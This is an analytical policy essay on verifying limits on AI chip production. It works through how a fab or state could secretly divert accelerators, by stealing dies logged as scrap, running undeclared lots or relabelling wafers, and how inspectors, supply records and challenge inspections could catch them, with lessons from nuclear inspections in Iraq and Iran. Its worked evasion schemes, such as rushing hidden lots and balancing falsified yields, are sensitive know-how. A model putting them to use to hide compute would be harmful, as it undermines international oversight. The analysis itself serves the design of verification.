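Every wafer in a fab follows a recipe, an ordered list of steps, and returns to the same groups of machines many times as its layers build up. *Hybrid ASP-based multi-objective scheduling of semiconductor manufacturing processes (Extended version)* (2023) explains that wafers at different stages therefore compete for the same machines. When a machine becomes free, the dispatching system picks the next lot of wafers from the queue. Products made with the same technology follow similar routes, according to *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026). So an accelerator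 and a phone processor made on one process would spend much of their time in the same queues.

The imaginary fab from earlier sections starts 50,000 wafers a month, 10,000 of them for accelerators. If it also ran 500 secret wafers a month, it would have about 50 extra carriers among 5,000, and an inspector walking past would see nothing unusual. The only evidence might be the extra lots, "scrapped" dies that nobody destroyed, or accelerators under another product's code. If any step moved to a separate site, it would probably be packaging, because a secret batch would stand out more on CoWoS lines, which handle little besides accelerators.

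### Baker's two routes at a declared fab

Baker considers two ways a declared fab could secretly make AI chips. It could declare all its machines but under-report their output, or it could install machines it hasn't declared.

| Baker's checks | Under-reported output | Undeclared machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruments | Counters on machines or their power systems | None |
| Inspections | None | Searches for machines, and checks of the building's layout for secret rooms |
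| Purchases | Undeclared materials | Undeclared materials or machines, perhaps with cameras at the few suppliers |
| Exits | Undeclared chips going out | Chips going out, machines or their parts coming in |

Under-reporting the output of a declared EUV machine would be easier than using a secret one, so it looks much more likely. At 15 EUV exposures per wafer, 500 undeclared wafers a month need 7,500 exposures. A machine that makes 150 exposures an hour could finish them in 50 hours. A company that bought a secret machine for this job would have to bring something the size of a bus onto the site undetected, then leave it idle most of the month.

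The remaining ways to detect a diverted line are instruments, purchases and exit checks. Dies are small enough to get past most exit checks. Purchases are also hard to use as evidence. Scher and Thiergart rate tracking materials and parts as moderately feasible, with one to three years of development, and doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI. They rate fab inspections as highly feasible within a year. The instruments therefore matter most, provided they record the mask as well as the wafer.

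### What three kinds of diversion would need

The table compares three illustrative schemes at the imaginary fab, assuming that half the dies work, each accelerator uses two dies and eight HBM stacks, 90% of packages survive, and a packaging wafer holds 15 accelerators.

| Needed each month | Insiders take 1,000 "scrap" dies | Company runs 500 undeclared wafers | Government relabels 2,000 wafers |
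| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masks | None | The existing set or a hidden duplicate | A duplicate set under a false name |
| Extra blank wafers | None | 500 | None |
| Extra EUV exposures | None | 7,500 | Few or none |
| People who must know | A few in testing and scrap handling | Managers in planning, IT, testing and shipping | Officials, and managers at several companies |
| Extra dies to test | None | 30,000 | 120,000 |
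| HBM stacks | 4,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| Packaging wafers | About 33 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Working accelerators | 450 | 6,750 | 27,000 |

### Insiders who take dies recorded as scrap

Two employees could divert 1,000 good accelerator dies a month. One would change the dies' test results from "pass" to "fail", which would lower the recorded yield by less than 0.2 percentage points, far too little for a statistical test to detect. The other would collect the dies, which weigh about 1.4 kg in total, after the wafers have been cut.

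Fabricating the dies is the hardest step, but turning them into accelerators still requires supplying memory, making interposers that fit the dies, joining the parts and testing the result. The insiders would therefore need a buyer with its own packaging capacity. Such buyers exist, since Huawei's accelerators contained dies that TSMC says it never supplied to Huawei.

The false test results exist from the first day, so inspectors who retested rejects immediately could find working dies among them. Once the insiders have removed the dies, the store of about 301,000 rejects is 1,000 short. If inspectors ask to see 229 rejects each month, chosen at random from the wafer maps, they have a 53% chance of asking for at least one missing die in a given month and a 95% chance over four months. The buyer's memory orders appear around the time packaging begins, and the first accelerators appear about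 eight weeks later. A chip whose identifier matches a "failed" die might not turn up for years, if ever.

Baker considers a similar trick, falsely reporting that finished chips have been melted. Inspectors would watch the destruction and leave surveillance equipment running when they weren't there. The same precautions would work for rejected dies, and the company would have good reason to cooperate, because the insiders are stealing from it and its customers. A year of this theft would yield 12,000 dies, about an eighth of the yearly limit of 100,000 suggested earlier. The theft would be a serious crime but probably not a serious violation of an AI agreement, unless a state was buying from insiders at many fabs.

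### A company that runs undeclared lots

Each month, the company secretly starts 20 lots of 25 wafers. If it copies an accelerator it already makes, it can use the existing masks. A new design would leave traces much earlier. The designer needs the foundry's process design kit, which contains the information required to design chips for a particular process. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that foundries and the makers of the main chip-design software (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) could help inspectors monitor who uses the kits and software.

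| Time after the first wafer starts | Trace |
| --- | --- |
| A year or more before, for a new design | Use of the design kit and software |
| Week 0 | 500 blanks that match no declared start |
| Weeks 0–11 | Extra exposures, and more carriers than the declared lots would fill |
| Weeks 11–15 | 5% more accelerator dies on the testers |
| Weeks 12–15 | 60,000 HBM stacks that no declared product needs |
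| Weeks 20–23 | 6,750 undeclared accelerators leaving the packaging plant |
| Later | Circuit boards, servers and a data centre |

The later traces are easier to see. The secret wafers add only 1% to the fab's wafer starts and exposures, but they add 5% to accelerator testing, memory use and packaging, because accelerators are a fifth of what the fab makes. An inspector who waited for this stronger evidence would still have about two months before the first chips were finished.

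The company could try to explain the extra memory by claiming that more packages had failed. If it declared 157,500 packages started and 135,000 finished, its packaging yield would appear to be 86% instead of 90%, which would account for the 60,000 stacks. But those packages would need 315,000 good dies, and the fab has declared only 300,000, so the company might also declare a wafer yield of 52.5% instead of 50%. The accounts would then balance, even though it had overstated its wafer yield and understated its packaging yield. Inspectors, however, would expect 22,500 broken packages and find only 15,750. This is a good reason to count failed packages and keep them under seal.

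The company could also make its secret wafers harder to find by rushing them through the fab. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis, analysed data from a Bosch chip plant in Reutlingen, Germany, and found that half the products spent more than 70% of their time in wafer fabrication waiting for a machine. That plant isn't a leading-edge fab, but if the imaginary fab had the same waiting times, a lot that skipped every queue could finish in a little over three weeks instead of 11. Only about 15 secret carriers would then be in the fab at any time, and inspectors would need more than three times as many random checks to find one. But the dispatching records would show the same lots going first at machine after machine while other lots were delayed. Honest companies also rush urgent orders, so inspectors should ask the company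 to declare its priority lots in advance.

After packaging, the chips still have to be built into servers before they can be used. For Nvidia's older H100, SemiAnalysis reports that Foxconn mounted the packages on modules, and Wistron joined eight modules on a board with cooling and four networking chips. Server makers then built the machines. A company hiding 6,750 accelerators a month would have to do all this itself or get help from other companies.

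### A government that directs the fab and its suppliers

Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat verification will come from well-resourced states. Suppose the fab declares 40,000 wafers a month as other products, and a government orders it to print accelerators on 2,000 of them. The fab can report the correct numbers of blanks, wafers and exposures and falsify only the product code and the name on the mask set.

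The diversion leaves evidence on the wafers within the first few weeks. One in 20 of the wafers declared as other products carries the wrong pattern, so 45 random checks would have a 90% chance of including one, provided the inspectors could recognise it. After 11 to 15 weeks, the phone and laptop companies named in the declarations would start receiving up to 5% fewer chips than the fab reported. If those companies are abroad, inspectors can ask them what arrived. The government could avoid this check by naming a state-owned company as the customer.

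Accelerator packaging would have to grow by 20%. If the packaging plant had no spare capacity, somebody would have to order equipment well before the first secret wafer was finished. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months. The accelerators would start to appear after 20 to 23 weeks and would need somewhere to run. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. But they can't rule out that a state actively hiding its data centres could conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. One month of this scheme would produce 27,000 accelerators.

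A government diverting a production line would leave more traces than a company would, but it could also suppress more of them. It could order the memory company and the packaging plant to file reports that match the fab's, and imprison employees who talk. It would have less control over the inspectors' own samples and over foreign customers and equipment suppliers. Eight weeks' output would exceed 100,000 good dies, so inspectors would need results from those sources quickly.

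### When several checks fail together

Suppose inspectors have four checks, each of which catches half of all violations. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all four miss a violation is (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16, so together they catch about 94%. But if all four rely on the fab's database, and its managers falsify it for half of all violations, the checks succeed or fail together. They then catch only 50%, the same as one check alone.

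Most real systems are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one actor can defeat all four checks, and that otherwise the checks are independent and each catches half of all violations. Together they catch 0.8 × 15/16 = 75% of violations. Ten such checks would catch just under 80%, and no number of them could catch more than 80%. Adding a single check that the actor can't influence would help much more. If it also caught half of all violations, the total would rise from 75% to 87.5%.

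Repeating a check likewise helps when its misses are due to chance. A check with a 50% chance of catching a continuing violation each month would have about a 98% chance of catching it within six months, if each month's result were independent. Repetition doesn't help if someone has rigged the counter, because the counter will miss the violation every month.

Baker's full scheme has at least five layers of defence against secret chips. Each way of getting chips to a hidden site faces at least two, each way of keeping them there faces at least two more, and human sources such as tips and interviews are another. This is sensible because a state that fools the fab inspectors still has to hide a data centre. But one government might be able to defeat several layers at once. At a fab whose government also controls its suppliers, purchase records and production records could fail together. Baker's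 estimate that the most reliable measures would catch at least 90% of attempts is therefore more convincing for a company acting alone than for a state.

A later report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six "largely independent" layers, each of which could verify compliance alone if fully developed. Three of them monitor chips in data centres, using security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for signals such as power use. The other three, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, could also uncover cheating at a fab. However, Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews on whether accomplices can lie undetected. A government could weaken both by giving the work to a small, loyal team.

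A better set of checks on a fab would depend on different people in several countries. Inspectors could run the lithography counters and test the rejects, foreign memory companies could report HBM deliveries, and customers abroad could confirm what they received. A government would need help from people outside its control to defeat all of these checks.

### If the state expels the inspectors

A government might also divert production openly. Scher and colleagues define breakout as a party's attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. At a fab, this would mean expelling the inspectors, keeping all the accelerators and using wafers meant for other chips to make more. The table shows what the government could get from the imaginary fab if it also controlled the testing, packaging and memory supply.

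| Where the chips are on the day of the expulsion | Accelerators | When they are ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In packaging | About 250,000 | From the first day until week 8 |
| In testing | 30,000–120,000 | Weeks 8–12 |
| On unfinished accelerator wafers | About 340,000 | From weeks 9–12 until weeks 20–23 |
| On new wafers switched from other products | Up to 540,000 extra a month | From weeks 20–23, if the state can package them |

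The first three rows add up to between 620,000 and 710,000 accelerators in about five months, no more than the fab would have made anyway. To use the extra wafers, the state would need 50,000 packaging wafers and 6 million HBM stacks a month, five times the normal amounts. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Chen reports market rumors that TSMC's entire CoWoS output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, so this one fab would need about a quarter of that. Without spare packaging lines, the state would mostly accumulate loose dies while it waited for new equipment.

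Rushing the wafers wouldn't change this much. A few priority lots can skip the queues, but a whole fab's worth can't.

The state might not have the later steps on its territory. Tom's Hardware reports that every die for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators made in Arizona still goes to Taiwan for packaging. The packaging company Amkor is building a plant in Arizona but doesn't expect to start production there until early 2028. If the American government took over the Arizona fab before then, it would have few ways to package the many dies the fab produces.

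Other countries would therefore have no warning of the first accelerators, but at least 20 weeks' warning of any made from newly started wafers. A large increase in output would probably take most of a year, unless the state had prepared for it.

Monitoring makes the start of a breakout obvious, though it can't stop one. Without inspectors to expel, a state could quietly switch wafers from phone chips to accelerators, and other governments might first hear of it when phone companies ran short of chips. Inspections would also give those governments an up-to-date count of wafers, dies and memory, from which they could work out how many accelerators to expect and when. The draft treaty has parties update their registers of chip clusters every 90 days, which would be too slow for a fab, since the hypothetical one here makes about 400,000 accelerators in that time. Inspectors should look especially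 for stockpiled HBM and unused packaging lines, since these would shorten the wait for accelerators the most.

How other governments would respond to the warning is much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that authorities could halt chip production as a last resort because so few plants exist, but they do not analyse the response to a violation. A state that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to obey an order to halt production. Scher and colleagues want AI chips concentrated in declared data centres partly because this makes them easier to disable, and they argue that a credible threat to disable them would discourage breakout. Other countries could also cut off memory, materials and machine repairs.

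An agreement could make a cutoff more effective by keeping stocks low. Suppose the packaging plant held only two weeks' supply of HBM, about 550,000 stacks, and foreign memory companies stopped deliveries on the day of the expulsion. If the packages already in assembly had their memory, the state could finish those packages and about 62,000 more, or roughly 310,000 accelerators in total. That is about half of what it would otherwise get. A state with its own HBM industry would lose much less.

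## Whether fabs could be kept undeclared

A state could make accelerators in a fab that inspectors didn't know about, without expelling or deceiving them. Even perfect checks at the declared fabs might not reveal it, because a secret fab could use its own wafers and machines, and every declared account would still balance.

Declared plants can expose a hidden one only if something passes between them. Inspectors found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had claimed, according to Baker. A secret fab might leave a similar discrepancy if it got its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a declared plant, but not if it had its own supply or used a chip design that didn't need HBM.

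### How inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The areas it inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Some of the secret work went on in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). Iraq's safeguards agreement essentially limited inspectors to particular points in declared facilities.

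Baker collects several explanations for why negotiators accepted this limit. They thought intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, that states would reject wider access, and that most states couldn't build a complete nuclear fuel cycle anyway. The last assumption closely resembles today's argument that a secret fab is too hard to build.

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered much wider inspections. In May 1991 the first team visited a site called Tarmiya, which Iraq said made transformers. The inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which didn't fit that description. Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs buried outside Tuwaitha. These were magnets for calutrons, machines that use a magnetic field to separate uranium isotopes.

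The United States had abandoned calutrons decades earlier. Thorne, who led one of the inspections, disagreed with people who called the process obsolete, because modern computers and magnets could greatly improve it for a state that didn't mind the expense.

Finding the magnets took two attempts. Iraq kept the second team out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team later arrived at another camp without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Other inspectors chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. The IAEA reported that Iraq had removed material after the chief inspector ordered that nothing be moved. In July, Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

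According to Hirsch (2004), pre-war estimates by outside intelligence put Iraq at least four or five years away from making enough material for a bomb, but its programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt in addition to their existing agreements. Those that do must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also ask to visit any location in the country with 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. They can wipe surfaces there to collect particles of nuclear material.

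These powers have limits. A state that can't open an undeclared location to inspectors only has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, for example at a neighbouring site. States can also decline to adopt the protocol. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137, but for another 61 it could conclude this only for the declared material. In 2026 the EU counted 63 states for which the IAEA was still working towards the conclusion for all material.

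Using its access rights under the protocol, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. However, Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026) reported that inspectors have had no access to some key Iranian sites since Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable", according to the IAEA (2026).

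The IAEA also still depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. Western agencies told it about a suspected reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed the building. Iran declared one of its enrichment plants shortly before Western governments revealed it, reportedly because Iran had learned that they knew about it. Baker concludes that the IAEA has no reliable process of its own for finding undeclared plants.

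A fab inspectorate would probably have the same weakness, because intelligence agencies share information voluntarily and may withhold it to protect a source or an ally. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would have good reason to look for the other's secret fabs but no reason to report its own. The inspectorate would need to accept tips from any government and verify them itself, since a government could supply false evidence against a rival.

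### What a secret fab would need

A commercial fab can cost tens of billions of dollars. A secret one could be much smaller, but it would still need everything in this table.

| Requirement | What might expose it | How a state might hide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building with a cleanroom | Satellite images of construction | Convert an existing factory |
| Electricity | An unexplained load, as at Tarmiya | Use a private generator |
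| Ultrapure water | A large treatment plant and its waste | Share a site with another industry |
| Lithography machines | The manufacturer's sales and delivery records | Buy through a front company, or use older machines |
| Servicing | Requests for engineers and spare parts | Take parts from other machines |
| Specialist staff | Leaks, or engineers who disappear from the industry | Keep the team small and isolated |
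| Wafers, resists and gases | Suppliers' records | Divert supplies from a declared fab |

EUV machines are the hardest part of a fab to keep secret, because the owner would have to obtain one without being traced through ASML's sales records and then keep it running without ASML's engineers.

Electricity is easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could power a secret data centre without using the public grid. It could power a fab the same way, although the fab would still have to get rid of the heat.

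For an undeclared fab, skilled staff may be harder to replace than electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. They think a country would find it very difficult to build state-of-the-art chip production without these people.

### Koopmanschap and Barten's argument

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten argued that frontier AI chips can still only be made in fabs too large and complex to build in secret, but that this will change as fewer or weaker chips become enough for a violation. They expect that secret data centres will by then be even harder to find than secret fabs.

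Fabs are harder to hide than data centres because they can't be scaled down in the same way. A cluster of 10,000 H100s probably needs distinctive cooling towers, but one of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. A fab needs at least one of every kind of machine in the process, even to make a single chip.

A secret fab could supply secret data centres for years. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if every new chip enters a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. If a secret fab were operating, they would have to keep searching.

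The claim that secret fabs are infeasible today depends on several assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators, leaving out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. They expect the supply chain to stay concentrated and assume that members of the agreement will normally refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to outsiders. They don't estimate how small a working fab could be.

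A state could use an older process in an undeclared fab. SMIC already makes Huawei's accelerators at 7 nm without EUV machines, and many older fabs have the immersion machines needed for this kind of production. The state might not have to build anything visible. A licence with the American 16/14 nm threshold would not cover a 28 nm fab that makes chips for cars, and its owner could quietly add the machines for a 14 nm process without declaring them. Ignoring such a fab because 14 nm is obsolete would repeat the mistake made about calutrons.

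Older chips do make the data centre easier to find, because they use more electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, chips five years behind the best need about ten times as much electricity for the same work. A cluster that would draw 10 megawatts with current chips would draw about 100 with the older ones, well above the level at which satellites can reliably find an unconcealed data centre. This somewhat overstates the difference, since part of the improvement comes from better chip designs, which a state could copy on an older process.

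A secret fab could also be a small pilot line. Using the imaginary fab's figures, a wafer gives 13.5 working accelerators, so 10,000 accelerators need only about 740 wafers, or 30 carriers. Yields would probably be much lower on a new line. If only 5% of dies worked, the line would need 7,400 wafers and about 111,000 EUV exposures, which one machine making 150 an hour could finish in a month. The size of fab needed is therefore not much of an obstacle to secrecy. The complexity of the process is a better reason to think a secret fab infeasible, because a pilot line needs nearly as many kinds of machine as a full-sized fab.

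Research centres such as imec in Belgium run small advanced lines. A state might find it easier to misuse one of these than to build its own in secret, so a licence should cover research lines even if they sell no chips.

AI could let a smaller team of engineers develop the complex manufacturing process an undeclared fab would need, by helping them choose recipes and trace the causes of defects. A smaller team would also mean fewer potential informants. The team would still have to test its recipes on real wafers, but it could get results much sooner than a commercial fab if it used a line where wafers didn't have to wait for machines. The state would also still need a lithography machine, though AI might help it design one. Scher and Thiergart warn more generally that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that work against an adversary with highly capable AI.

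Koopmanschap and Barten therefore look right about the newest chips, at least while ASML remains the only source of EUV machines. Their claim is much less certain for accelerators made at 7 to 14 nm.

### Finding a secret fab

MIRI proposes a combination of supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers in response to the objection that states would cheat. Scher and Thiergart also say that building a secret chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their feasibility ratings, which also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

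Satellites can search a whole country without its permission, but a fab may look like many other large factories. Suppose analysts examine 10,000 industrial buildings, one of which is a secret fab. If they have a 90% chance of flagging the fab and wrongly flag 1% of the other buildings, they get about 100 false leads. Suppose they then check every lead against supplier records, and this check has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the first check's. About one false lead remains, and the fab has an 81% chance of being flagged both times.

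Supplier records are most useful for equipment that few companies make. They can still fail, as Iraq's large, well-funded and highly successful network for buying nuclear equipment showed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was stricter, requiring Iran to get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. Parties to a fab agreement could require similar approval for lithography machines and their spare parts. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chipmaking equipment would help as the computing needed for a violation falls, but only two of the eight proposals they compare include export controls on this equipment. None of these measures would help much against a state that made its own machines.

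Whistleblowers could reveal a fab that had no foreign suppliers. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected using their information, and three people shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, because a state might stop employees from contacting inspectors. Inspectors wouldn't know whom to interview at a secret fab, but they could ask what had happened to process engineers who suddenly left the industry. Some will have retired or taken permitted jobs on secret projects, so a disappearance would only be a reason to investigate further.

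### Demanding access to a suspect site

Once inspectors have a plausible lead, a challenge inspection can settle whether it points to an undeclared fab, but governments may disagree about how many inspections to allow. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and that inspections were also opportunities to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

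A fab agreement would face the same problem if its first checks produced too many false alarms. Seven inspections a year would be more than enough to follow up two leads, but far too few for 100.

The rules for approving an inspection matter as much as the number of inspections. The MIRI draft requires consensus in its Executive Council. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which isn't in force, would require 30 votes from its 51-member council. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can request access itself. Its older agreements also allowed "special inspections", but the agency rarely used them and generally waited for credible evidence of a violation. It didn't carry one out in Syria even after Israel had bombed the suspected reactor.

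An innocent state may also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets. In principle, the IAEA can report a state simply because it can't verify that the state is complying. Baker finds that in practice the agency seems to wait for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. If a fab inspectorate did the same, a guilty state could gain months by refusing politely.

Inspectors at a suspect fab couldn't wipe a wall for traces of accelerators, but the evidence would be harder to remove than it was in Iraq. Trucks emptied an Iraqi camp within three days, whereas removing lithography machines would probably take much longer and would leave a cleanroom behind. Inspectors who arrived within 24 hours could start by looking only for a cleanroom and lithography machines. If they found a fab whose owner claimed to run an old process, they could choose some wafers and examine the transistors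 under an electron microscope. Fins or stacked sheets would show that the fab needed a licence. A visit this limited would reveal few trade secrets, so an innocent state would have less reason to refuse it.
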